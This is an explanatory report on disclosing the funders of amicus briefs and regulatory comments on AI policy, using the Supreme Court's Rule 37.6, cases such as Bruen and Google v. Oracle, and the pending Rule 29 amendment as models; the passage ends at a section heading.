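# Naming the funders of AI policy submissions: the Supreme Court's amicus disclosure rule as a model

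## Who files on AI policy, and why their funding matters

In the United States, people and organisations with no formal part in a court case or an agency's decision can still put their views on the record. In court, they file an amicus curiae (Latin for "friend of the court") brief. An amicus (plural amici) is neither suing nor being sued, but wants to inform or persuade the judges. Before a regulator, they send a written comment on a proposed rule or answer a more open call for views. AI companies, their trade groups, think tanks, campaigners, academics and many private citizens use both routes.

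The person or group that signs a filing may not have paid for it. The Supreme Court's Rule 37.6 partly addresses this by requiring most amici to name certain people who gave money for the brief. Comments to regulators serve much the same purpose as briefs, so the rule is a natural model for disclosing who funds submissions on AI policy.

### Getting a view before a court

An amicus in the Supreme Court needs a lawyer admitted to practise there and must meet a deadline. The Supreme Court (2022) removed the other main requirement, so since January 2023 an amicus has not needed the parties' consent or the Court's permission. Under the Supreme Court's *Rules of the Court* (2026), outsiders can file a brief while the justices are deciding whether to take a case. If the justices agree to hear it, outsiders can file again within seven days of the brief of the side they support. The Court welcomes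 briefs that raise relevant matter the parties have left out, but considers that any other brief "burdens the Court" (Rule 37).

The justices may adopt an amicus's argument, cite its facts or ignore it, and Rule 37 does not require them to reply. *A Friend of a Friend* (Williams, 2025) recounts that Justice Ginsburg admitted briefs from well-connected authors, such as prominent members of the Supreme Court bar, are much more likely to be read in full than ordinary ones. Williams concludes that those who can afford such authors have an advantage.

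Supreme Court Report's *Friends of the Court*, an online tally of docket data, shows 1,926 amicus briefs in cases docketed in the term that began in October 2024, and 15,481 over nine terms. Three quarters of the filers appear only once, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, led 320 briefs and the US Chamber of Commerce led 263. The tally also shows that the Court took 13.8% of the paid petitions that had amicus support at the petition stage, against 2.1% of those without. This difference is poor evidence that the briefs work because, as the site notes, amici choose cases that already look likely to succeed.

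### Getting a view before a regulator

Congress often leaves the detail of a law to a federal agency, which usually fills it in by notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, considers them and then issues a final rule. Unlike an amicus, a commenter who raises a significant point is entitled to a response. Levin, in an essay for the Yale Law Journal's online forum, describes how the Supreme Court came to treat responding as a duty under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs rulemaking. The Court wrote in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers* that an agency must "consider and respond to significant comments". If an agency ignores a serious objection, a court may strike down the rule.

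A comment's significance depends on its content. Marcum and Paine (2026), former federal officials who had to read and answer comments, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Act does not require agencies to consider how many they receive. One comment with new data can carry more legal weight than a thousand copies of the same letter.

Researchers disagree about how far comments change rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews early studies that found little sign of disproportionate business influence, and later ones, with more data, that found well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, do have disproportionate influence. Alexander Love then examined 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that in roughly two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Love argues that agencies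 acknowledge comments, especially those from well-resourced groups, to build a record that will survive a lawsuit. If so, spending money on a comment is more likely to get it acknowledged in the record than to change the rule.

A request for information is looser, because an agency issues one before a proposed rule, or without any rule in view, and owes the respondents very little. The best-known AI example is the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), issued for the White House. Each individual or institution could send one response of up to 15 pages. The response had to carry the filer's name and a statement allowing the government to reuse the contents "without attribution", but the notice contained no question about funding. The government promised to consider the comments. *AI in every home*, an analysis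 from IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, explains that the resulting plan was only advisory.

NITRD, the federal coordination office that ran the exercise, posted 10,068 responses. That is about five times the number of amicus briefs filed in all the cases docketed in a Supreme Court term.

### Who the filers are

Most of the 10,068 responses came from private citizens. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), a think tank's analysis of the responses, attributes 9,313 to individuals. About 40% of these individuals gave no name or an obvious pseudonym, although the notice required a name. IFP picked out 721 responses from organisations as the most likely to contain substantive ideas, while the IAPP, sorting the same responses, arrived at about 755. Tran and colleagues studied comments from 40 federal AI dockets (a docket is the public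 file on one proceeding). They began with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing very short ones, duplicates and unreadable files. Businesses writing for themselves were the largest group, with 709.

A company that files in its own name has already disclosed what matters most. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard working paper on the Action Plan responses, records that OpenAI asked for federal law to override state AI laws and that Anthropic wanted mandatory testing of models for national security risks. Readers can see that each company had a stake in the outcome without a funding statement. The stake of a venture capital firm such as Andreessen Horowitz is slightly harder to see because it lies in the companies the firm has invested in, but readers at least know where to look. The argument for a funding rule therefore rests on filers other than companies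 and investors.

Companies in an industry fund trade associations to speak for their shared interests. Two such associations, the Business Software Alliance and the US Chamber of Commerce, answered the Action Plan request. A reader can tell the industry from an association's name, but not which members paid most or pressed for the position it took, and members may well disagree about AI. Carvão and colleagues found that Meta opposed export controls on open model weights (the downloadable files that make up a trained model), while Anthropic asked for formal restrictions on powerful models outside aligned nations. An association with members on both sides of that question has to choose a side or keep its position vague.

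Tran and colleagues found that, in comments of equal length, trade groups and coalitions cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, and government sources at more than twice the rate. They see a division of labour in which firms rely on informal sources and associations engage agencies in legal terms. The study did not measure influence. But if agencies answer comments partly to protect themselves in court, they will want to answer those that cite a lot of law, and these tend to come from groups whose backers are harder to identify.

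In a coalition, several organisations sign one document. In August 2026, for example, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined a call for the Federal Trade Commission to withdraw a proposed policy statement on accuracy in AI systems (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*). A list of signatories shows who agrees with a text, but not who drafted it or paid for it.

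With think tanks and advocacy groups, even the industry behind the funding can be unclear. The Center for AI Policy and the International Center for Law & Economics both filed responses on the Action Plan, and readers can't tell from either name who supports the organisation. Such groups may receive an earmarked contribution, meaning money to prepare one particular filing, or they may rely on general support, meaning grants and gifts that the donor has not tied to any filing. Readers face the same difficulty with a safety campaign that depends on two or three philanthropists as with a free-market institute that depends on corporate gifts.

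Even careful researchers struggle to sort these filers by name. In counting the full set of responses, Carvão and colleagues grouped trade associations from every industry with charities, universities and private individuals as "civil society". They also manually moved one nonprofit made up of technology companies from "Big Tech" to civil society. These choices were consistent with their definitions, but they mean that the 9,318 comments counted as civil society are not all independent of industry.

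Academics file alone or in large groups. SCOTUSblog counted 838 scholars' signatures on the briefs that the Supreme Court cited in *Dobbs*, the 2022 abortion case. An academic's authority rests on independence. Tran and colleagues also found that university commenters on AI dockets cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses, so academics' filings look the most like neutral evidence. But the same study reviews earlier work that describes AI firms paying for academic research and sponsoring academic events. Such a grant is very different from a fee for writing a comment, and whoever writes a disclosure rule has to decide where between the two the duty to disclose begins.

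Most individuals have no funder to name, since sending a comment is free, but money can enter through organised campaigns. Tran and colleagues reproduce two comments on AI and copyright, one from an artist in the animation industry and the other from the owner of a small animation business. Apart from such personal details, the wording is almost the same. Someone wrote the common text, but a reader who saw only one of the comments would have no reason to suspect that its text was shared.

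### What disclosure is for

People who want funders named have different aims, and a rule that serves one aim may do nothing for another.

The usual argument is that decision makers can weigh a filing better if they know who paid for it. Williams reports that the committee responsible for the federal appeals courts' rules compared this to election law, where knowing the donors helps voters judge candidates. Disclosure would likewise help judges assess the people trying to persuade them. Williams is uneasy about this because an argument should be judged on its merits, and a judge who looks at the name behind it invites an accusation of bias. The objection is strong where a filing contains only legal reasoning, which the judge can check by reading it, but much weaker for factual claims, such as an estimate of what a testing requirement would cost developers or an assurance that the filer speaks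 for small start-ups.

Regulators depend on claims of that kind. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, cited by Tran and colleagues, respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Tran and colleagues checked 779 commenters on AI policy for self-citation and found that 56% cited their own organisation's work at least once. When businesses cited their own research papers, 75 of the 117 citations were to preprints, which had not yet passed peer review. Readers can see when a company cites itself, but they can't tell that a think tank is citing research by a company that funds it unless somebody discloses the tie.

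Courts also have a narrower worry, that a party can pay for an amicus brief to get around its own page limit and gain a voice that sounds independent. Williams describes Rule 29, the appeals courts' counterpart to the Supreme Court rule, as aimed at preventing this. Rulemaking has no parties and anyone may write, but page limits can still apply. The Action Plan request allowed one response of 15 pages, and a company that also financed another organisation's response would have got around that limit. Where no limit applies, the main gain from a second filing is that a position looks more widely shared than it is.

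Conflicts of interest are a separate reason for disclosure. A conflict arises when someone who is supposed to exercise independent judgment has a reason to favour one result. That person may be the filer, such as a professor with a consulting contract, or a judge or official who owns shares in the company that paid for the filing. Judges and officials need to know who paid before they decide the matter, so that they can step aside if they have a conflict. The research that a filing cites can also be conflicted. Tran and colleagues point to a study of comments on federal tobacco rules, in which opponents of the rules relied more than supporters did on sources that had conflicts of interest or lacked peer review. Naming the funders of the comments would not have revealed these problems in the sources.

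Finally, the public has its own reasons to know who funds a submission, even if no official ever looks at the funder's name. When the IAPP compared the finished Action Plan with what organisations had requested, it found that the plan took up their frequent calls for data centre and energy infrastructure. The plan left out copyright, which nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals had raised. A citizen would want to know whether the calls for infrastructure came from many independent organisations or from a few companies speaking through several groups. Informing the public also reduces donors' privacy more than the other aims of disclosure do. Telling the court in confidence could be enough to guard against a second brief or a judge's conflict of interest, but informing the public means telling everyone, including people who may wish the donor harm.

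The Supreme Court wrote its disclosure rule for cases with two sides, page limits and a lawyer behind every brief. A regulator's AI docket has no parties, often no limit on length, and thousands of filers who have never hired a lawyer, so some parts of the rule may not work there.

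## What the Supreme Court rule requires and what it leaves out

Rule 37.6, a single paragraph, requires an amicus to report whether a party's lawyer wrote the brief, whether a party or its lawyer paid for it, and who else paid. It exempts some payers and most government filers. The current rules took effect on 16 March 2026, and the changes that the Supreme Court (2026) adopted that February did not change Rule 37.6.

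Anyone who wants to copy the rule should start from the official text, because secondary versions contain errors. *Newly Released Supreme Court Guidelines for Amicus Curiae Briefs* (2019), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring, replaces the words that exempt members and counsel with an ellipsis, so a reader would think that a trade association must name every member who pays for a brief. Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court Rule 37* has "every person or entity" where the official text has "every person". Lawyers usually take "person" to include companies, but a member of the public filling in a regulator's form might not, so adding "or entity" would make the form clearer.

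### The text

The Supreme Court's rule requires an amicus to state whether "counsel for a party authored the brief in whole or in part". This covers a party's lawyers but not its economists or policy staff, and it does not specify how much editing counts as authorship.

The amicus must also state whether a party or its lawyer contributed money that was "intended to fund the preparation or submission" of its brief. It can answer yes or no without giving an amount. As worded, this requirement has no exemption for members of the amicus. If Google belonged to a trade association and gave it money for a brief in Google's own case, the association would have to report that a party had paid.

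Finally, the amicus must name every person who made such a contribution, except the amicus itself, its members and its counsel. This is the only part of the rule that requires names, and it applies to contributions of any size. The exception for members (the member exemption) lets a company that is not a party pay for its trade association's entire brief and stay anonymous. A regulator's docket has no parties, so if an agency copied the rule word for word, only this duty to name outside contributors would have any effect.

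The rule's funding provisions cover only money, so an amicus need not disclose that a researcher worked on its brief unpaid or that an employer lent it a researcher for a month. The Clerk's Office, which handles the Court's filings, even forbids amici to thank or credit non-lawyers for helping to prepare a brief (Supreme Court, *Memorandum to Those Intending to File an Amicus Curiae Brief*, 2023). If a rule for AI policy submissions copied the Court's, an AI company's policy staff could draft a think tank's comment to a regulator for free, and the think tank could truthfully report that nobody had contributed money and that no party's lawyer had written the text.

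The disclosure goes in the first footnote on the first page of text, so a judge sees it before the argument. If no outsider contributed, the Clerk's Office considers it "better practice" for the amicus to say so. Small differences in the wording of these footnotes matter. People United for Privacy Foundation (2025), which defends the anonymity of donors, certified that no "person other than Amicus Curiae" had contributed money for its brief. Democracy 21, which campaigns for disclosure of election spending, filed a brief with a congressman and denied contributions from anyone "other than amici curiae, their members, or their counsel". Only the privacy group thus ruled out money given by members for the brief. Nothing suggests that a member did pay for the Democracy 21 brief. But the rule's exemption for members does not cover a member who is also a party to the case, and Democracy 21's wording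 would be accurate even if such a member had paid.

Government filers are exempt if their official lawyer submits the brief. That lawyer is the Solicitor General for the United States, the authorised legal representative for an agency, the attorney general for a state, and the law officer for a tribe, city, county or town. Legislators who file for themselves are not exempt.

The Court also collects less about who owns an amicus than about who owns a party. A company that is a party must name its parent corporations and any publicly held company that owns 10% or more of its stock. Since March 2026, it must also list any stock ticker symbols so that an electronic system can check for conflicts of interest. The Court does not require this disclosure in amicus briefs.

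### How the rule reached its present form

The Court adopted the rule in 1997. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse and Representative Hank Johnson, both Democrats, have pressed the courts for years to widen it. Their 2021 letter to the federal judiciary's rules committee, *Funding Disclosure Requirements for Amicus Curiae Briefs*, quotes a press account that traces the rule to the worry about parties buying themselves a second brief. *Party-Funded Amicus Briefs in Massachusetts* (Quenzer, 2022) quotes a similar explanation from a standard treatise on Supreme Court practice that says the Court believed some parties "had been silently authoring or financing" briefs in their own support.

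The Supreme Court's *Rule 37. Brief for an Amicus Curiae* (2003) is the early version. It already required disclosure of authorship by a party's lawyer and the names of outside contributors, with the same exemptions for members and counsel. It had no separate requirement to disclose money from the parties. An unrelated group that a party paid for a brief had to name that party as an outside contributor, but an association did not have to disclose a payment from a party that belonged to it, because the member exemption applied.

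In 2007 the Court proposed to close this gap by requiring amici to state whether a party or its lawyer "is a member of the amicus curiae", or had contributed money to the brief. SCOTUSblog's *Practitioners’ Reactions To Proposed Revisions To Supreme Court Rules* describes Supreme Court lawyers' reactions at a forum in Georgetown. They objected most to the membership question. It applied to lawyers on both sides, so the Democratic Party, if it filed a brief, might have to reveal that an attorney in the Solicitor General's office was a member. An association would have to check every lawyer in a large case against its membership rolls, including those with common names. Some groups kept their rolls confidential, and forced disclosure might raise First Amendment questions. Some lawyers also feared that ordinary dues would count as a contribution to the brief.

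Others at the forum sympathised with the aim. A party could give a group a large sum on the understanding that the group would file briefs supporting the party, in one case or in general, and nobody would have to report it. Many thought the Court should tighten the rules on such indirect contributions and leave lawyers' memberships alone.

The final text dropped the membership question, kept the question about parties' money and added the words "intended to fund". Those words resolved the worry about dues, but they also made disclosure depend on the donor's intent, which outsiders can rarely check. A gift made on a general understanding about future support in court can pass as an ordinary donation.

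### Money for the organisation, not the brief

The rule never requires disclosure of general support, however large. In *Google v. Oracle*, a copyright case between two technology companies, the Internet Accountability Project filed a brief supporting Oracle. The group, a nonprofit that does not disclose its funders, declared that no party had made a contribution intended to fund the brief. Bloomberg then reported that Oracle had given the group between $25,000 and $99,999 in 2019, and that Google had donated to at least ten groups that filed on Google's side. As Whitehouse and Johnson accept, the rule did not require anyone to mention these gifts unless the donor had earmarked them for a brief.

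Some filers disclosed more than the rule requires. In a letter to the Court, Senator Whitehouse's office (2020) counted at least four that reported financial support from one of the parties. The footnotes reproduced in the letter show a wider range of ties. In two, the amici disclosed that their lawyer had advised Google earlier in the same dispute. In another, two trade associations disclosed that Google was a member. Rule 37.6 covers none of these facts, but the lawyers evidently thought the justices would want to know them.

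Even earmarked money may go undisclosed if a filer reads "preparation or submission" narrowly. Whitehouse and Johnson suggest the phrase could mean only the formatting, printing and delivery of a brief. In their example from 2015, a nonprofit called the Judicial Education Project asked the Bradley Foundation, a conservative funder, for $200,000 to coordinate and develop amicus briefs in two Supreme Court cases, and the foundation's staff recommended granting $150,000. None of the amici on the side that Bradley favoured named the foundation in their briefs. Whitehouse and Johnson concede that this may or may not have broken the rule.

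The narrow reading is weak, because preparing a brief ordinarily includes researching and writing it. The route of the money is a harder problem, because the grant was to go to a coordinator rather than to the groups that signed the briefs, and the rule has no provision for tracing a payment back through an intermediary. An amicus could name only the coordinator, or nobody if the coordinator had supplied services instead of cash, and the foundation would not be disclosed.

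### Money from members

The member exemption also hides some earmarked money. The US Chamber of Commerce does not publish its membership. In a brief in *Epic Systems v. Lewis*, an employment case, it stated that no person "other than amicus, its members, or its counsel" had contributed money. Readers therefore cannot tell whether any members contributed, or which ones.

Whitehouse and Johnson argue that the exemption also lets parties secretly fund briefs through associations they belong to. This holds for dues but not for earmarked money, because the 2007 text requires an amicus to report a party's contribution whether or not the party is a member. They are also right that companies that are not parties but have a large stake in the decision can fund briefs secretly this way. The rule does not define a member, so a company could join an association just before a filing, pay for the brief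 and remain unnamed.

Scott Harris, the Clerk of the Court, defended the rule's current scope in a letter to Senator Whitehouse in February 2019. He wrote that disclosure of money for a particular brief "provides information about funding directly aimed at advocating specific positions", whereas a duty to reveal all members or donors might "infringe upon the associational rights" of the group that files. He concluded that the rule "strikes a balance", and relied on *NAACP v. Alabama*, the 1958 case in which the Court protected the names of a civil rights organisation's members. Whitehouse's office replied that those members had faced threats to their physical safety, and that large foundations and corporations face nothing comparable. The Wall Street Journal editorial *No Friend-of-the-Court Senator* (2019) accused Whitehouse of trying to "muzzle" people who put legal arguments to the Court.

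Harris's reasoning is a good argument against requiring full donor lists, which would expose people who gave for quite different purposes. It is a weaker argument for the member exemption. A member who pays for a particular brief is also funding a specific position, and an association could name the two or three members who paid without disclosing its full list. The risk to those named may be serious for a small campaign group with unpopular views and slight for a technology company that already lobbies in its own name, but the rule treats both alike.

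In September 2020, Harris forwarded the correspondence to the judiciary's rules committee and suggested that it consider amending the appeals courts' version of the rule. Harris added that the committee's work would help the Supreme Court decide whether to amend its own, as Hank Johnson's office recounts in *Johnson, Whitehouse Urge Judicial Conference to Finalize Strong Rules Governing Amicus Brief* (2023).

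### Small donors to a single brief

The Court has enforced the rule against a crowdfunded brief. In 2018 the U.S. Alcohol Policy Alliance paid for an amicus brief partly through GoFundMe, with donations of $25 to $500. The Court rejected the brief because it did not name all the donors. The Alliance refunded the donors who wished to stay anonymous and refiled the brief with the names of the rest. The Court's public information office explained that the Clerk's Office reads the rule "to preclude an amicus from filing a brief if contributors are anonymous".

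Whitehouse complained to the Chief Justice in January 2019 that the Court was not enforcing the rule fairly, according to Roll Call's *Sheldon Whitehouse takes aim at funding disclosure for court briefs* (2019). His complaint is a better criticism of the rule's wording than of its enforcement. The GoFundMe donors had given money for one brief, and the Alliance evidently could not treat them as members, so the rule required their names. Oracle's gift to the Internet Accountability Project was at least 50 times as large as any of theirs, but as far as anyone has established, it was general support. The rule does not require disclosure of general support, so the Clerk's Office can't reject a brief for omitting it.

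The result is still hard to defend if the purpose is to expose influence. A donor of $25 cannot control what a brief argues. The burden also falls on people who pool money for a single filing, because an established organisation can pay from its general budget. If a regulator adopted the text unchanged for an AI docket, illustrators who pooled money to commission a comment on copyright would be named, while an AI developer's annual dues to a trade association would not be disclosed.

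### The *Bruen* briefs

The Supreme Court's June 2022 decision in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* greatly widened the right to carry a gun in public. The association that brought the case is a state affiliate of the National Rifle Association (NRA), which paid for the litigation. The Trace, a newsroom that covers gun violence, compared the 49 amicus briefs on the NRA's side with court records and tax filings. Over two decades, the NRA had given money to at least 12 of the groups and individuals behind those briefs. Only one of the 12 briefs disclosed a connection. The Trace receives grants from Everytown for Gun Safety, a group on the other side of the debate, but its figures come largely from records that others can check.

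The NRA was not a party, so an amicus did not have to state whether the NRA had paid when answering the question about party money. An amicus had to name the NRA, as an outsider, only if the NRA had given money for that particular brief. The Trace could not establish that it had.

David Hardy, a lawyer who filed one of the briefs in July 2021, had received more than $750,000 in grants from an NRA legal fund since 2002. The latest grant, $10,000 for research and writing, came six months before the brief. Hardy told The Trace that an affiliate of another gun rights group had paid for all the work on the brief. If so, he complied with the rule, which does not cover past grants or grants for other writing.

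Robert Dowlut, formerly the NRA's general counsel, earned $3.7 million in salary and benefits there between 2002 and 2018. His brief was for Bay Colony Weapons Collectors, a Massachusetts club of about 60 members, and a footnote stated that only the club had funded the filing. The club's treasurer recalled that Dowlut had approached her in search of a Massachusetts organisation to represent, then donated the labour and took a nominal fee. The footnote may have been accurate, because free work is not a monetary contribution and an amicus need not report money from its own counsel. But a reader would have wrongly supposed that the club had decided to address the Court and then hired a lawyer.

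Chuck Michel's law firm, which filed two *Bruen* briefs for other groups, had charged the NRA $843,000 since July 2019 for work that included "amicus matters". If any of that money had paid for the briefs, the rule would have required them to name the NRA. The Trace reports nothing that ties the bill to *Bruen*. Stephen Halbrook, another lawyer the NRA has long paid, filed a brief for the National African American Gun Association that did not mention the NRA. In at least three other federal cases, his briefs for the same association had disclosed NRA funding. So the rule can reveal a funder when the filer accepts that the money was for the brief.

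The only disclosure among the 12 came from Sarah Gervase, the NRA's assistant general counsel, who wrote a brief for the group Italo-American Jurists and Attorneys. She identified herself as an NRA employee, which was more informative than her statement that only the group or its counsel had contributed money.

Everytown had also given grants since 2018 to at least five of the 35 organisations that filed in support of New York, including $3.8 million in 2019 to March for Our Lives, a youth movement against gun violence. Tax filings describe the grants as having purposes other than legal advocacy, and the lawyer for March for Our Lives said that nobody had paid for the work on its brief. Rule 37.6 required no more disclosure from these groups than from those with NRA money. If a judge ought to know about large general grants, that applies to grants on both sides.

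A duty to name major donors would have revealed only some of this. The NRA had given more than $500,000 since 2018 to the Independence Institute, a Colorado think tank that filed a brief, and a rule requiring amici to name their large funders might have disclosed that support. Hardy, Dowlut and Michel were lawyers for the amici, so a list of the amici's donors would not have shown payments to them. At least 24 of the briefs also cited scholars whom the NRA had long supported, and a statement about who funded the brief would not reveal the NRA's support for those scholars.

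### Copies and extensions in other courts

The federal appeals courts have used the same model since December 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure* took effect. Rule 29 requires an amicus to state whether a party's counsel wrote the brief, whether a party or its counsel helped pay for it, and which outsiders did. Like the Supreme Court's rule, it does not require the amicus to name its own members or counsel as funders. Eid's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules* (2026) quotes that exemption as current law, after the judiciary withdrew a package of changes in March 2026. Unlike the Supreme Court, the appeals courts also require a corporate amicus to file an ownership statement like the one that parties file (Legal Information Institute, *Rule 29. Brief of an Amicus Curiae*).

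The U.S. Tax Court's *Rule 151.1. Brief of an Amicus Curiae* follows Rule 29 almost word for word, including the ownership statement. An amicus needs the Tax Court's permission to file, so the court can still turn briefs away in a way the Supreme Court gave up in 2023. But it collects no more information about funding than the Supreme Court does.

Massachusetts went further because its highest court had met problems that funding did not explain. In *Aspinall v. Philip Morris* (2004), a manufacturers' association disclosed that three tobacco companies had paid for its brief, but not that the law firm behind the brief was also defending Philip Morris in a similar case elsewhere. The court objected only to the omission. Three days later it struck out a firefighters' brief because one party's law firm had written it. In 2015 it criticised a lawyer who had represented a town earlier in a dispute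 and then filed a brief in her own name supporting the town.

Since 2019, the state's Rule 17(c)(5) has therefore required an amicus to disclose certain links to the parties as well as the usual facts about authorship and funding. The amicus must report whether it or its counsel represents, or has represented, one of the parties in another proceeding on similar issues. It must also report whether it or its counsel was a party, or represented a party, in a proceeding or transaction now at issue. According to the official notes, an amicus need not disclose that it merely coordinated arguments or shared drafts with a party.

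| What the amicus must disclose | Supreme Court | Federal appeals courts | Tax Court | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship by a party's counsel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, or by the party itself |
| Earmarked money from a party | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Names of outsiders who earmarked money | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Names of non-party members who earmarked money | No | No | No | No |
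| General support | No | No | No | No |
| Ownership of a corporate amicus | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Past or present legal work for a party | No | No | No | Yes, on related matters |

The Massachusetts clause would probably have covered the lawyers in *Google v. Oracle* who had advised Google earlier in the dispute. It would have missed most of the ties in *Bruen*, because it covers only work for a party, and most of the lawyers with ties in that case had worked for the NRA, which was financing a party's case. A rule would have to include work for such funders to cover those ties. For use on a regulator's docket, the clause would have to replace "party" with something else, such as any company that the proposed rule would regulate.

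Massachusetts has also had to consider what should happen when an amicus honestly discloses funding linked to a party. In *H1 Lincoln v. South Washington Street* (2022), one retail association reported that a party had helped pay for its brief, and another reported money from a company affiliated with that party. The opposing party asked the court to strike both briefs. The associations answered that the rule required disclosure of the payments but did not forbid making them. The court avoided ruling on the request by not relying on the briefs, and it sent the question to its advisory committee.

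Quenzer, a former chief staff counsel at that court, doubts that judges can discount a persuasive argument once they know that a party paid for it. Quenzer also points out that such a footnote conveys little, because "contributed money" can mean a few hundred dollars for printing or tens of thousands in legal fees. Quenzer therefore suggests that an amicus might have to state what the party paid for, or how much it paid, in dollars or as a share of the cost.

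## The attempt to widen the rule in the federal appeals courts

Since 2021 a committee of judges, lawyers and academics has been working on an amendment to Rule 29, the appeals courts' version of the Supreme Court rule. Under the amendment's current text, courts would learn more about an amicus's ties to the parties and slightly less about money from anyone else. The amendment is not yet in force.

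Changing a federal court rule takes about three years, according to the U.S. Courts web page *Pending Rules and Forms Amendments*. An advisory committee drafts the change and publishes it for comment. The draft then goes to the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure, usually called the Standing Committee, and from there to the Judicial Conference, the judiciary's policy-making body. If the Supreme Court adopts the change, it sends the text to Congress, which can block it.

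### From Congress to the rules committee

Senator Whitehouse first tried legislation, introducing the AMICUS Act in the U.S. Congress in 2019. It applied to anyone who filed at least three amicus briefs in a calendar year in the Supreme Court and the appeals courts. Each brief would have to name every person who "contributed to the preparation or submission of the amicus brief". It would also have to name anyone who gave the filer more than $100,000 in the previous year, or supplied at least 3% of its gross revenue. The 3% test did not apply to filers who were individuals, and the bill exempted some kinds of receipts. Whitehouse kept both thresholds when he reintroduced the bill in 2021.

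The bill went much further than Rule 37.6. It covered general support, and because "contributed" was not limited to money, a filer would apparently have had to name a company that lent it staff to write the brief. Filers had to name any donor who met either money test, so the 3% test mattered for groups with revenue below about $3.3 million and the $100,000 test for larger ones. The three-brief minimum spared occasional filers the paperwork, but a funder could stay hidden by working through a group that seldom goes to court, such as the Massachusetts gun club in *Bruen*.

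Congress has not passed the bill. Harris, the Supreme Court's clerk, had objected before Whitehouse introduced it. Whitehouse's October 2021 essay, *A Flood of Judicial Lobbying*, quotes Harris's warning that such legislation "would intrude into areas historically left to the Court". That objection concerns who should write the rule, so it does not apply when the judiciary amends its own rules.

Whitehouse and Representative Johnson therefore wrote to the judiciary in 2021, and it recorded their letter as a formal suggestion for amending Rule 29. In December 2023, while the committee was still working, they sent the Judicial Conference an article about amici in major Supreme Court cases who had not disclosed the donors they shared, according to Sen. Sheldon Whitehouse's office (2024). The article named Leonard Leo, a conservative legal activist, and his network of organisations. Whitehouse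 has also proposed a broader bill on Supreme Court ethics that would require parties and amici to disclose recent gifts and travel they had given a justice.

### The 2024 draft

The advisory committee approved a draft for publication in April 2024, and the judiciary opened it for comment that August. The draft was more modest than the AMICUS Act but contained several new provisions.

| Proposal in the 2024 draft | What became of it by June 2026 |
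|---|---|
| Disclose a party that supplies 25% or more of the amicus's revenue | Dropped in April 2025 |
| Name members of less than 12 months' standing who gave more than $100 for the brief | Withdrawn in March 2026, removed in April 2026 |
| Stop naming outsiders who gave $100 or less for the brief | Kept |
| Disclose majority ownership or control of the amicus by parties or their lawyers | Kept |
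| Give the creation date of an amicus less than 12 months old | Kept |
| Make a party supply a disclosure that the amicus left out | Kept, but only for the party's own involvement |
| Require the court's permission for every brief from a non-government amicus | Dropped in 2025 |

The last proposal had nothing to do with money, yet it drew the most united opposition. It would have required an amicus in the appeals courts to get the court's permission to file. An amicus can now file without permission if all the parties consent, which they usually do. Lawyers who act for businesses and lawyers who sue them both wanted to keep that option. Washington Legal Foundation's *Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 29* (2024), a comment from a free-market legal group, began its account of the draft with the permission requirement. The American Association for Justice's *Proposed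 Amendments to Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 29* (2025), a comment filed the following January by a group that represents trial lawyers, also lists the end of filing by consent first among the changes. The committee gave way and restored the consent option.

A second dispute concerned a new statement of what amicus briefs are for. Under the draft, courts were to disfavour certain redundant briefs. The National Women's Law Center, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and other groups objected in February 2025. The Center's *NWLC Joins Comment Letter to Federal Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules* (2025) reports that the revised text dropped the language the groups had opposed and now follows the Supreme Court's wording. The committee moved its remark about redundancy to the rule's explanatory note.

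### The argument over disclosure

Commenters were more divided about disclosure. The Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) says the public "did not speak with one voice" on it and acknowledges considerable opposition.

Supporters of disclosure worry about briefs that share a donor, because a judge who reads them separately cannot notice the connection. Opponents had complained about the work involved in disclosure. Whitehouse replied that the lawyers who organise these "flotillas" of briefs "already know how the flotillas are assembled, and by whom" (Sen. Sheldon Whitehouse's office, 2025). That is a good answer where one organiser recruits the amici and arranges the money, but a poor one for an association that would have to search its accounts and membership rolls because one of its members might have paid. None of the draft's new provisions would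 have required amici to disclose who had coordinated them.

The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, described the proposals from Whitehouse and Johnson as "onerous" and as part of a partisan effort to harm political enemies and weaken confidence in the courts. The sponsors' motives don't determine whether a disclosure rule would be useful, especially one that applies equally to groups on the left. But the accusation reflects a serious worry that a public list of an organisation's backers can be used against them, even if the judges wanted it for a different purpose.

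The plaintiffs' bar had more practical doubts. In a guide to the draft, AAJ (2024) asked its members whether 25% was a reasonable threshold, given that the AMICUS Act used 3%, the corporate ownership rule used 10%, and a case could be made for 50%. It also asked whether the disclosures would help courts at all.

The committee replied to several of these points in its explanatory note, which its chair, Judge Eid, attached to her May 2026 report. It answered the objection that only a brief's legal reasoning matters by saying that courts sometimes consider who an amicus is and what perspective it brings, so some information about the amicus protects the integrity of the process.

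The committee asked for more disclosure about parties than about other funders. One reason was the familiar worry that a party might buy itself a second brief. Checking for ties to parties is also much less of a burden, because a case has only a few parties, while other funders could be anyone.

It refused to extend the rule to general support from outsiders because, much as Harris had argued in 2019, naming those donors would give the court less information while placing a greater burden on the donors. That reasoning is less convincing when a donor supplies most of a group's budget, since they may influence what the group files without mentioning a brief.

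### Money and control from a party

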